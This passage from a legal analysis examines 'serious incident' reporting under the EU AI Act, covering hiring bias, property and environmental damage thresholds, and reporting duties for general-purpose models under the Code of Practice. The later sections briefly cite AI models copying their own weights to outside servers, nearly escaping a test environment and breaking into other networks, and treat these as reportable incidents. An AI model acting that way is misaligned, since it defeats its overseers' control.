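In its questionnaire, the European Commission asked for examples of infringements that do and do not meet the large-scale test, but did not ask whether the test was right. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found the character limits on answers so tight that it published a longer version of its response (Pandit (2025), in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*). No equality body appears to have published a detailed view on the test.

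### A hiring tool with 50 applicants, and with 50,000

Suppose a tool screens job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. Half the applicants are women, and they are as well qualified as the men. The tool passes 40% of the men but only 28% of the women, and the employer has no justification for the difference. (The rates are invented.)

| | 50 applicants | 50,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
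| Men who pass | 10 of 25 | 10,000 of 25,000 |
| Women who pass | 7 of 25 | 7,000 of 25,000 |
| Women who would pass at the men's rate | 10 | 10,000 |
| Women who lose a place because of the gap | 3 | 3,000 |
| Those women as a share of all applicants | 6% | 6% |

By any ordinary understanding, 3,000 women is a large scale and three is not. But the bias is the same in both columns, and each woman who loses a place is harmed as much in one case as in the other.

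The number of applicants also affects what anyone can prove. If the tool had distributed its 17 passes among the 50 applicants at random, a gap of three or more in either direction would appear about 55% of the time, so the employer would have no reason to suspect anything. With 50,000 applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

A provider may learn of the bias without statistics. In 2018 Reuters reported that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". If engineers found such a rule in a tool that had screened only 50 people, they would know it could treat the next 49,950 the same way. A reporting system meant to give early warning should cover that finding.

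The 50,000 applicants may also be spread over 1,000 employers with 50 applicants each. AFME complained that it was unclear whether the large-scale condition applies to deployers. If each employer counts only its own applicants, none has a serious incident to report to the provider under Article 26(5). The provider could add up the results, but the employers would not send it any. The final guidance should therefore say that scale means the number of people the system has affected across all deployers. Deployers should inform the provider of a suspected bias even if their own numbers are small.

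### Where might "large scale" begin?

AFME asked for objective criteria and pointed to the Commission's figure for property damage, 5% of the purchase price. A numerical threshold for rights is possible. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* concludes that measuring risk and protecting fundamental rights are compatible.

DORA, the EU law on computer failures in finance, already sets numerical thresholds, including effects on more than 10% of users or on 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes these thresholds as an intermediate approach that is measurable and suited to how companies operate.

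The user and client thresholds would give the same result for both cases of the hiring tool, and that result depends far more on who counts as affected than on the number of applicants. If only the women who lost a place count, they are 6% of applicants in both columns, so both cases fall below the 10% threshold. The tool would have to screen about 1.7 million people before 100,000 women lost a place. If every woman counts, because the tool treated them all less favourably, the share is 50% and both cases qualify.

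The GDPR requires some organisations that process sensitive data on a "large scale" to appoint a data protection officer, but it does not define the term with a number. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities declined to set one and told organisations to consider the number or proportion of people affected, the amount of data, and the duration and geographical extent of the processing. Those factors would give providers more guidance than paragraph 26 does.

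The Commission has also avoided numbers in a newer method for researchers whose AI projects it funds. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method grades likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Under a similar scale for incidents, the gravest infringements could be reportable even if they affected only one person, while less grave ones could be reportable only if they affected more people.

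The examples in paragraph 26 do not include numbers either. They describe patterns, such as a system that "excludes" certain groups or "frequently" misidentifies people. Providers would therefore do best to treat a bias as large in scale once they know it is systematic, meaning that the tool will apply it to every applicant of the same kind. The tool with 50 applicants would then be reportable if its engineers had found the rule that marks women down, but not if they had found only a gap of three.

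Finding systematic bias by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from using. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. In 2026 the European Union extended that permission to deployers, and to other AI systems and models. Employers now have a firmer legal basis for checking their own results, though small employers will still have too few applicants to detect much bias.

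### Widespread infringement

If an infringement under limb (c) also counts as a "widespread infringement", the provider has two days to report it instead of 15. The law firm Freshfields summarise the term as a cross-border breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, collective interests. Article 3(61) describes two situations:

- A breach harms people living in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or took place, where the provider or its representative is based, or where the deployer is established if the deployer committed it.
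- The same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three member states at the same time.

The Act has neither "and" nor "or" between the two. They are almost certainly alternatives, because the definition closely follows one in the EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which does have "or".

Suppose a Dutch company sells the biased hiring tool to employers in Belgium and Germany. If the breach originated in the Netherlands, where the company built the tool, it has harmed women in two other countries and the two-day deadline applies. The company could argue that the discrimination took place in Belgium and Germany, where the employers rejected the women, so those are not "other" countries. The second situation would not settle the matter, since it requires three countries. If a French employer also used the tool, the company would find it much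 harder to argue against the two-day deadline.

In the draft, the Commission explains "collective interests" as interests that a group shares. Its examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. None concerns discrimination, although women's interest in fair access to jobs seems to fit the explanation, and a high-risk AI system is much more likely to harm that interest than those in the examples. The consultation invited further examples.

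Because the Commission considers that a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident, the large-scale condition applies to widespread infringements too. If a tool unlawfully rejected ten women in each of three countries, the infringement might meet the definition in Article 3(61) and still not have to be reported. That is odd, because legislators gave widespread infringements one of the shortest reporting deadlines in the Act. Legislators who set a special deadline for cross-border harm to groups also probably expected the ordinary 15-day reports under limb (c) to include smaller infringements, which counts against the large-scale condition itself.

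Two days is a very short time for reporting discrimination, which is usually detected from months of data. A provider might know that its tool is biased but not know which countries employers have used the faulty version in. The cautious course is to send an incomplete first report within two days. The Commission recommends this for critical infrastructure but gives no such advice for infringements of rights.

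### The bodies that enforce fundamental rights

When a market surveillance authority receives a report under limb (c), it must inform the national bodies that Article 77 covers. Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, a government page, lists their fields, which include data protection, equal treatment, the protection of consumers, children and employees, media supervision and elections. The list also suggests how many areas of EU law limb (c) might reach, since Article 77 describes these bodies in nearly the same words as limb (c) uses.

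These bodies may know more about discrimination than a market surveillance authority that has mainly dealt with products such as lifts or toys. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, they can request information and documents from that authority. Where necessary, the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. If the documents are not enough to determine whether an infringement has occurred, the body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system.

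Before the amendment, the bodies could request documentation on Annex III systems directly and only had to inform the authority. They now have to make their requests through the authority, although the new wording covers a wider range of information and requires the two sides to cooperate closely. When the amendments were still a proposal, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned that they risked eroding the protection of rights (IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*). It also wanted revisions that would make market surveillance authorities draw properly on expertise in fundamental rights.

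These bodies would receive fewer reports under the large-scale condition. An equality body often starts from one person's complaint, and a rejected applicant rarely knows what the software did. Reports of smaller infringements could help the body connect her case with others. AFME objected that such reports would overlap with employment law and the GDPR, but neither generally requires a company to tell an authority that its software has discriminated. The GDPR's reporting duty in Article 33 concerns breaches of security that expose, alter or destroy personal data. It might cover AFME's example of a credit system whose input data become corrupted, but not a model that works as designed and rejects people by postcode.

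## When is harm to property or the environment serious?

Limb (d) covers "serious harm to property or the environment". For property, the European Commission proposes a threshold set as a percentage of the purchase price, the only numerical threshold for harm in its draft. For the environment, the Commission draws on two directives and leaves its own list of examples unfinished.

### The 5% test

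The European Commission's draft guidance considers damage to property serious if the property "can no longer be used for its intended purpose" (paragraph 27). The amount of damage, the repair cost and the loss of value are "not decisive", but "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) presents the loss of use and the 5% threshold as conditions that both apply.

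Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a fire on an industrial estate too low in the queue. The delay lets the fire reach a phone, a car and a chemical plant. (The repair costs are invented.)

| | €400 phone | €20,000 car | €40 million plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the purchase price | €20 | €1,000 | €2 million |
| Unusable, damage above 5% | Heat destroys it, €400: serious | Wiring melts, €3,000: serious | Control room burns, €5 million: serious |
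| Unusable, damage below 5% | Charging port melts, €15: not serious | Tyres melt, €600: not serious | Cables burn and production stops for two months, €1.5 million: not serious |
| Still usable, damage above 5% | Screen cracks, €100: not serious | Paint blisters, €2,500: not serious | Office wing burns, €4 million: not serious |

The 5% figure excludes almost no damage to cheap things, because few phone repairs cost less than €20. The loss-of-use test therefore decides nearly every such case, and one ruined phone is a serious incident. The 5% figure excludes much more damage to expensive things. The two-month shutdown costs 3,750 times as much as the phone but would not qualify under it. A provider could cite the Commission's general footnote on seriousness, which mentions scale and monetary value, to exclude the phone, but under paragraph 27 the amount of damage is "not decisive".

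The result also depends on what counts as "the property". The burned cables are 3.75% of the plant, but if the property is the cables alone, the fire destroyed all of it. The same question applies to the melted tyres. A provider will prefer to measure damage against the largest unit it can justify, and paragraph 27 does not prevent this.

Purchase price is an awkward measure too. A house that a family bought for €30,000 in 1975 has a threshold of €1,500, whatever it is worth today. An old car that cost €20,000 and is now worth €900 could be destroyed by fire without the loss reaching its €1,000 threshold. Inherited property may have no purchase price. Replacement cost would be a better measure in all three cases.

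Other laws use fixed amounts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the $1 billion threshold for property damage in SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, with the €100,000 financial threshold in DORA. Only the three losses at the plant exceed €100,000, and no loss in the table comes near $1 billion.

The Commission could add two fixed amounts to its test. Damage above the higher amount would always count as serious, and damage below the other, much lower amount normally would not. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive had a lower limit of €500 for property damage, which legislators dropped in the 2024 revision. But a lower limit is easier to defend for reporting than for compensation, because the owner of a ruined phone can still claim its price if nobody files a report.

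A lower limit would need a rule for repeated faults. If one defect ruins the charging ports of 10,000 phones at €15 each, the damage totals €150,000, but no single phone meets the 5% test. Paragraph 27 has no rule for adding up such damage, whereas DORA, as Gomez and colleagues point out, requires financial firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause.

### Cultural value, livelihoods and knock-on effects

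The Commission lists four other parameters: the property's cultural or historical significance, the effect of the loss on people's livelihoods or quality of life, whether the property can be restored, and "ripple effects" on surrounding areas or related operations. It does not explain how these relate to the loss-of-use test.

The Commission's wording can be read to allow damage to be serious even if the property keeps its use. Damage "is deemed to be serious if" the property loses its use, which makes loss of use sufficient but not necessary. Otherwise, permanent soot stains from the fire on a medieval altarpiece would not be serious because the altarpiece could still hang in its church, which would be a strange result. The 5% figure also appears only in the entry on economic impact, so the other parameters can arguably establish seriousness without it.

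That reading would cover the altarpiece, and probably the plant's two-month shutdown if its workers lost their wages. The drawback is that providers could no longer rule out a report by calculating 5% of a price. The words "in any case" also give some support to the stricter view that the 5% figure is a minimum for all property damage. The Commission should clarify which reading it intends.

### Data, software and money

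Neither the Act nor the draft settles whether "property" includes data. The most useful comparison is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for two separate kinds of damage: damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption of data" not used for professional purposes.

The better reading is that lost data alone falls outside limb (d), although the point is arguable. The directive's separate entry for data suggests that EU legislators did not think "property" included data, or they would not have needed the entry. They adopted the AI Act in the same year, 2024, without such an entry. Paragraph 27 is also hard to apply to data such as family photographs, which have no purchase price. The argument for including data is that the directive shows EU law now treats lost data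 as a real loss, and that a reporting duty meant to protect the public should not be narrower. The question also matters for damage to a hacked company's systems.

If a faulty software update leaves a phone unable to start, the phone has lost its use without being physically broken. The Commission refers to "usability or substance", so it does not require physical damage. If the same update deletes the owner's photographs but the phone still works, only the data are lost. The loss of personal data might infringe the GDPR and so come under limb (c), subject to the Commission's large-scale condition.

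The case for counting purely financial loss as harm to property is weaker. Suppose an AI system for assessing benefit claims wrongly stops a woman's payments of €800 a month. She loses money, but nothing she owns is damaged. The Commission mentions livelihoods only as something that "property loss or damage" affects. A recital of the Product Liability Directive likewise says that pure economic loss should not by itself create liability. Stopping her payments would fit better under limb (c) if it broke an EU rule that protects her rights.

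The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, and the Commission should copy this exclusion. Without it, if the AI safety component in a high-risk talking toy overheated and destroyed the toy, that would count as a total loss of property. The manufacturer would then have to report to the market surveillance authority what is otherwise a warranty claim. The Commission should not copy the directive's exclusion of property that people use only for work, because that would exclude damage to the chemical plant.

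### What the Commission borrows from environmental law

The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires operators to prevent and repair certain kinds of environmental damage. In paragraph 28, the Commission summarises these as harm to protected species and habitats, water and land. The summary omits that the directive covers only significant damage. The directive lets authorities disregard harm to species and habitats that will soon recover without help.

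The Commission's other source is the Environmental Crime Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024), which sets minimum rules on offences and penalties. It covers more of the environment than the 2004 directive. A recital in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1203* uses "environment" in a wide sense that includes air, soil, ecosystems and wild plants and animals.

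From this directive, the Commission takes four factors for assessing damage:

- the baseline condition of the affected environment
- whether the damage is short-term, medium-term or long-lasting
- its extent
- its reversibility

The Commission uses the Environmental Crime Directive's factors slightly differently from the Directive itself. Under the Directive, the factors help to determine whether damage is "substantial", and assessors must consider "one or more" of them where relevant, according to Fieldfisher's *Entry into force of the Environmental Crime Directive*. The Commission uses them to test whether damage is "serious" and writes that they "must be taken into account".

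The change of wording matters because the Commission also cites a much higher threshold. In paragraph 28, it describes the directive's gravest offences, which involve widespread damage that is irreversible or long-lasting. The Commission never says whether "serious" in the AI Act means that level of damage or "substantial" damage.

"Substantial" is the better match for "serious". Legislators reserved the higher level for offences that deserve heavier penalties, and a report under Article 73 is not a penalty. A recital in the European Parliament's text of the directive includes substantial damage among the consequences that can make unlawful conduct a crime, if the conduct is intentional or, in some cases, seriously negligent. If substantial damage can make conduct criminal, it should also be serious enough to report.

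The Commission's examples of environmental harm set no threshold for seriousness. Paragraph 30 lists only "contamination of environmental resources" and "disruption of natural ecosystems". A cup of diesel contaminates a garden pond, but few people would call that serious. The Commission also treats contamination as a sign that a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible, again without setting a minimum. It should tie both examples to the four factors.

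### A treatment plant releases untreated water

Suppose an AI system at a sewage works misreads a sensor and opens an outlet, and 20,000 cubic metres of untreated sewage escape overnight. The four factors give different results depending on where the sewage goes. (The effects are invented.)

| Factor | Protected trout river | Industrial canal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline condition | Clean, with many fish | Already polluted, with few fish |
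| Duration | Fish numbers take three years to recover | Water returns to its usual state in four days |
| Extent | Fish die along 8 km | The sewage stays within 500 metres |
| Reversibility | Reversible with restocking | Reversible without help |
| Substantial damage? | Very probably | Probably not |
| Among the gravest offences, if a crime? | Doubtful | No |
| "Contamination"? | Yes | Yes |

The river example shows why the choice of threshold matters. The damage is reversible, so it would reach the higher level only if three years counts as "long-lasting" and 8 km counts as "widespread". The baseline is also more complicated than it appears in the table. There is less left to damage in a polluted canal, but a stressed fish population may be less able to survive another spill, and the Commission does not say whether a poor baseline should make the harm more or less serious.

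Even the river case might not have to be reported under Article 73. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the "supply" of water, which does not obviously include sewage treatment. If the system ran the ordinary treatment process, it might not be a safety component either. Even if it met both conditions, only infringements of fundamental rights would have to be reported under the Commission's reading of the exemption for equivalent reporting duties. The operator would normally have to tell the environmental authority, because the 2004 directive requires operators to report environmental damage without delay. But that authority does not supervise the software, which other sewage works may be using.

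Article 1 of the Act mentions environmental protection alongside fundamental rights, and *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, concludes that "fundamental rights" in the Act should be read to include it. On that reading, a spill that broke EU water law might come under limb (c), which the exemption does not affect. However, the paper makes this argument about risk assessment, and the argument is less persuasive for Article 3(49), where legislators listed the environment separately in limb (d). The paper also acknowledges that the Charter treats environmental protection as an objective rule, not an individual right.

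Article 73 would apply more easily if the emergency-call system gave a fire at a chemical warehouse too low a priority and the water used to fight it carried contaminants into the river. The article no longer covers AI-controlled pesticide sprayers, because they are machinery, which the 2026 amendment removed from its scope.

If the contaminated water entered the Danube in Austria and harmed people's shared interests in Slovakia and Hungary, the spill might also be a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days. To qualify, an act or omission behind the spill must also have broken an EU law protecting individuals.

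### Slow harm and energy use

Article 3(49) does not require the malfunction or the harm to be sudden. If a faulty AI controller releases slightly too much phosphorus into a lake every day for two years, and algae then kill the fish, one continuing malfunction has led to the harm. It is difficult to decide when the 15-day reporting period begins, because no single day's discharge was serious and the provider may never see the lake.

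Gomez and colleagues call ongoing harm without a clear beginning or end a "standing condition", and argue that rules built around discrete events tend to miss it. They propose monitoring harm against a baseline and acting on an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. Their examples concern psychological harm and manipulation, but this approach would work better for the lake, because phosphorus is easy to measure. The provider could investigate when discharges rose, long before the fish died.

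Ordinary energy use is much harder to fit into the definition. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, writes that providers of high-risk systems must report direct or indirect environmental harm as a serious incident. This omits the requirements that the harm be serious and that an incident or malfunction led to it. A data centre that uses the expected amount of electricity has not malfunctioned, even if its emissions are very large.

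A fault that wastes energy would count as a malfunction, but the harm it causes probably would not count as serious. Suppose an error in a heating system wastes 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At about 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the EU average, this causes 2,000 tonnes of emissions, less than a millionth of the EU's annual total. Nobody could show that a particular drought or flood would not have occurred "in its concrete form" without the fault.

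The Act deals with energy mainly through documentation. Providers of general-purpose models must record the energy they use in development, but *AI, Climate, and Regulation* criticises the Act for leaving out inference, the everyday running of a finished model. It cites research finding that 200 to 500 million uses of the BLOOM language models consumed as much energy as training them. It also found no duty to report AI's water consumption or the emissions from applications such as oil exploration. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission has since consulted on a possible label and on how to measure energy use and emissions, including those from inference. Regular measurement suits this kind of harm much better than incident reports do.

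### Comments on limb (d)

The European Commission asked whether respondents agreed with its property parameters and its environmental examples, and invited additions to both. It allowed 500 characters for further examples of environmental harm, compared with 1,500 for health or infrastructure. It did not ask how "serious" relates to the thresholds in the two environmental directives.

AFME skipped all four questions and mentioned the 5% figure only in passing, in an answer on fundamental rights, which is weak evidence of its view on property. BSA (2025), the software industry group, asked the Commission to "ensure proportionality" in what counts as a serious incident. That request would support a minimum threshold that excludes the ruined phone. No insurer or environmental organisation appears to have published detailed comments on limb (d), although insurers have long experience of valuing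 damaged property and could have explained the problems with using the purchase price.

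## How does the definition apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the definition in Article 3(49) mentions only events in which "an AI system" has an incident or malfunctions. Read literally, this definition does not cover the models that Article 55 regulates. Under recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. For example, ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model that generates its answers is one of its components.

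The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation, and the Commission can designate others. Experts drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the Code) on the assumption that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the vice-chairs, includes their warning that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models.

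The September 2025 draft covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not settle how the definition applies to models. In paragraph 4, the European Commission excludes reports about models with systemic risk. In paragraph 50, it acknowledges that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" "only in relation to AI systems", and refers providers to the Code and to its separate guidelines on general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins also noted the exclusion, and advised companies subject to both regimes to align their reporting where possible.

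### How the Commission applies the term to models

In paragraph 103 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office replaces "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model" for the four listed harms. Any incident or malfunctioning of a model that directly or indirectly leads to one of those harms is a serious incident.

The AI Office also considers that the duty to report covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. The parameters, which include the weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. In self-exfiltration, the model itself copies its parameters out of secure storage.

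A cybersecurity breach does not have to cause any of the four harms to be reportable. If a thief copies a model's weights and never uses them, the AI Office still expects a report, even though nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed.

The Commission approved this text as a draft on 18 July 2025 and reportedly formally adopted the guidelines in November, as C(2025) 7719. Nobody seems to have reported a change to the passage on serious incidents. Its paragraph number may have changed, because some cross-references in the July text point to the wrong paragraphs.

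The Commission does not explain in the model guidelines what makes harm to health or property "serious". Its tests for high-risk systems, such as damage above 5% of the purchase price, do not formally apply to models. Its requirement that an infringement of fundamental rights be large in scale does not formally apply to them either.

The missing threshold matters most for limb (c). In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children. If that answer broke the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, the plain wording of limb (c) would cover it. A model with hundreds of millions of users could produce many such errors every day. The AI Office probably does not want a report on each one, but it has not published a test for excluding them.

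### Commitment 9 of the Code

The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter contains four measures on serious incidents.

**Measure 9.1** covers how signatories find incidents. They must consider methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and monitoring of known malware. They must also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Finally, they must make it easier for users, and for companies that build on the model, to report incidents to the signatories or the authorities.

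**Measure 9.2** sets the contents of a report. The first report covers seven points:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- the company's response
- what the company recommends that the authorities do

As the company obtains the information, it must add to later reports an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe patterns that it noticed while monitoring the model and can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The final report must contain both the analysis and the description.

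**Measure 9.3** sets the deadlines, and **Measure 9.4** requires signatories to keep their records for at least five years.

Signatories have to start collecting information before an incident occurs because, according to one of the Code's recitals, the relevant information is often dispersed and a company may lose or overwrite it before learning of the incident. For example, a company that deletes its logs after a week may be unable to reconstruct how its model contributed to a death that a newspaper reports a month later.

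Under the same recital, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares such reports to data breach reports under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, since a root-cause analysis could show that the company had neglected its separate duties to mitigate risks and secure the model, and the Code does not commit the AI Office to ignoring such evidence.

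### The deadlines

Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Code adds specific deadlines, most of which match those in Article 73.

| | Article 73, high-risk systems | The Code, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate class |
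| Serious cybersecurity breach | No such class | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| The period starts when the company learns of | The serious incident | Its model's involvement in the incident |
| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed deadline | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

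The Code's deadlines are more lenient than they look because they start when a provider learns of its model's involvement. If a provider reads about a death in the news in January but learns only in April that its model played a part, its ten days to report start in April. Signatories can also miss a deadline in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

The rules on later reports are stricter than those in Article 73. Suppose a company discovers on 1 June that someone has stolen its model's weights. It must send an initial report by 6 June. If it sends that report on 6 June, it must send updates by 4 July and 1 August. If it resolves the incident on 10 August, it must send the final report by 9 October.

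Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Nobody can reliably retrieve stolen weights, so a company could correctly treat a theft as resolved while the thieves still had a working copy of the model.

### Where the Code and the guidelines differ

Under the guidelines, one of the four harms must follow from an "incident or malfunctioning" of the model. The Code requires only that the model's "involvement" directly or indirectly led to the harm, so it largely avoids the difficulty with systems that work as built. If a model follows instructions perfectly and helps a user plan a poisoning, the company could argue under the guidelines that the model did not malfunction, but it would find it much harder to deny the model's involvement.

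The two documents also describe cybersecurity breaches differently. The Commission refers to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally means attacks on the company that makes the model. The Code requires the model's involvement to have led to the breach, which better describes an attack by the model.

| Event | Model guidelines | The Code |
|---|---|---|
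| A thief uses an employee's password to copy the weights | Covered | Covered, although the model did not cause the theft |
| A model copies its own weights to an outside server | Covered | Covered |
| A model breaks into another company's network | Arguable | Covered, if the breach is serious |
| Criminals steal customers' payment details from the company | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless the model played a part |

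The first row is based on Measure 9.3, which names exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor". The Code would make little sense if it named theft by outsiders but excluded it because the model was only the thing stolen. Since the definition also covers access, reaching the weights without copying them may be enough.

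The third row became important with the break-ins of 2026, in which AI models got into other organisations' systems.

Neither document explains when a cybersecurity breach is "serious". Stealing an unreleased, highly capable model clearly should qualify. It is less clear whether stealing an old model should qualify if similar models are free to download. The Code exempts models from its security commitment if they are less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, which suggests that such a theft matters much less.

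### Near misses

A signatory does not have to file an incident report about a near miss. Measure 9.2 mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident that happened, and the signatory can leave them out of its initial report.

The AI Office may still learn of a near miss through another part of the Code. Before releasing a model, signatories give the Office a "Model Report", which explains why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, and the measure lists a near miss as one example of such grounds. They must give the Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

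Suppose a model helps a user design a dangerous pathogen, and police arrest the user before anyone falls ill. None of the listed harms has occurred, so Commitment 9 probably requires no report. But if the company had argued that its filters would block such requests, it would have to revise the Model Report. The Code only requires the company to finish the revision within "a reasonable amount of time", so the Office could learn of the case much later than it would of a death.

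Measure 7.6 also covers near misses involving "a similar model", which can belong to another company. If one company discloses that its model almost escaped from a test environment, its competitors may have to reconsider their own reports. Article 73 has no comparable way of spreading lessons between providers.

### The template of November 2025

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The form is separate from the draft form for high-risk systems, and its fields follow the list in Measure 9.2. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission aims to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help providers keep their commitments under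 the Code.

act legal noticed that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. That is an odd omission when a single incident can produce four or more reports with different required contents. A provider can easily solve the problem by stating the report's status in the text.

Providers must send their reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This applies whether or not they have signed the Code.

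### What binds whom

Article 55(1)(c) binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. The model guidelines are not binding, although the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Code is voluntary, though act legal describes Commitment 9 as "a set of binding obligations" for those who accept it. However, the fines in Article 101 apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code.

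Companies that signed the Code in 2025 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have implemented. A signatory that sends a report on day 12 instead of day 5 would lose some of that benefit, but the Commission would still have to show "undue delay" under Article 55 before fining it for the late report.

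Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. A non-signatory is not bound by the Code's five-day deadline, but it must tell the AI Office how it complies by other means. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company that allowed itself 30 days to report a death would have to explain why that was not undue delay when its competitors had accepted ten. The Code's deadlines will probably influence what the Commission expects of non-signatories too.

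Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendment did not suspend or defer these duties. Older models have a transition period, however. Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Adam Raine, the teenager who died in April 2025, had used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Article 55 would not have covered his case even if he had lived in the EU, because it did not yet apply when he died.

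The transition period may also cover some new products. The European Commission treats as one model everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, which is the first and most general stage of training, and says the transition period covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company could therefore argue that the period covers a version released in 2026 if the same pre-training run produced something already on the market in July 2025. This argument follows from the Commission's wording, although the Commission is unlikely to welcome it for a version with much greater capabilities.

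### Could a company dispute the Commission's reading?

Serious incidents can clearly involve models, since Article 55(1)(c) would otherwise have no effect and recital 115 refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A company could argue that it has to report only incidents in AI systems that run on its model. This would rarely change whether a company must report one of the four listed harms, because a model can do very little until someone connects it to an interface or other software, which makes it part of a system.

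The extension to cybersecurity breaches is more doubtful. Stealing a model's weights does not in itself cause any of the harms in Article 3(49). The thief might use the weights to cause harm later, but legislators removed from the definition any harm that only "might" follow. Recital 115 also deals with serious incidents and cybersecurity in separate sentences, which suggests that the legislators saw them as separate duties.

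The Commission justifies the extension by saying that breaches can affect a provider's obligations under Article 55(1)(b) and (d), which concern systemic risks and cybersecurity. That explains why the AI Office would want to know about a breach, but neither provision requires a report. The wording of paragraph 103 also suggests some caution. The Commission writes that the reporting obligation "covers" serious breaches, and only then explains what, "apart from this", it considers a "serious incident".

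The best argument for the Commission's position is that the Act does not define a serious incident specifically for models, so the term must take some of its meaning from Article 55. The theft of a powerful model's weights is practically irreversible and may be the worst thing that can happen to the model's security, so it would be strange if a provider had to report one user's broken wrist but not such a theft.

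On balance, the text favours the company. If a non-signatory failed to report a theft and no listed harm had followed, it would have a good chance of persuading the Court of Justice that it had not breached Article 55(1)(c). The Court has full power to cancel or reduce a fine under Article 101.

Signatories are in a weaker position, because they have expressly agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. They could argue from the Code's glossary, which gives priority to the Act's definitions of terms that Article 3 defines, including "serious incident". But using the glossary to cancel an explicit deadline would be unconvincing, because Measure 9.3 lists cybersecurity breaches separately and a recital says that the chapter should be interpreted in accordance with the AI Office's guidance.

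The dispute may never reach a court. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for information it needs to assess compliance, so it could ask whether anyone has stolen the company's weights. It can fine a provider for refusing to answer or answering falsely, whatever "serious incident" means. But this works only if the Commission thinks to ask, so it is a poor substitute for a prompt report.

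According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mainly relied on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers when the dialogues are insufficient.

### From an application back to the model

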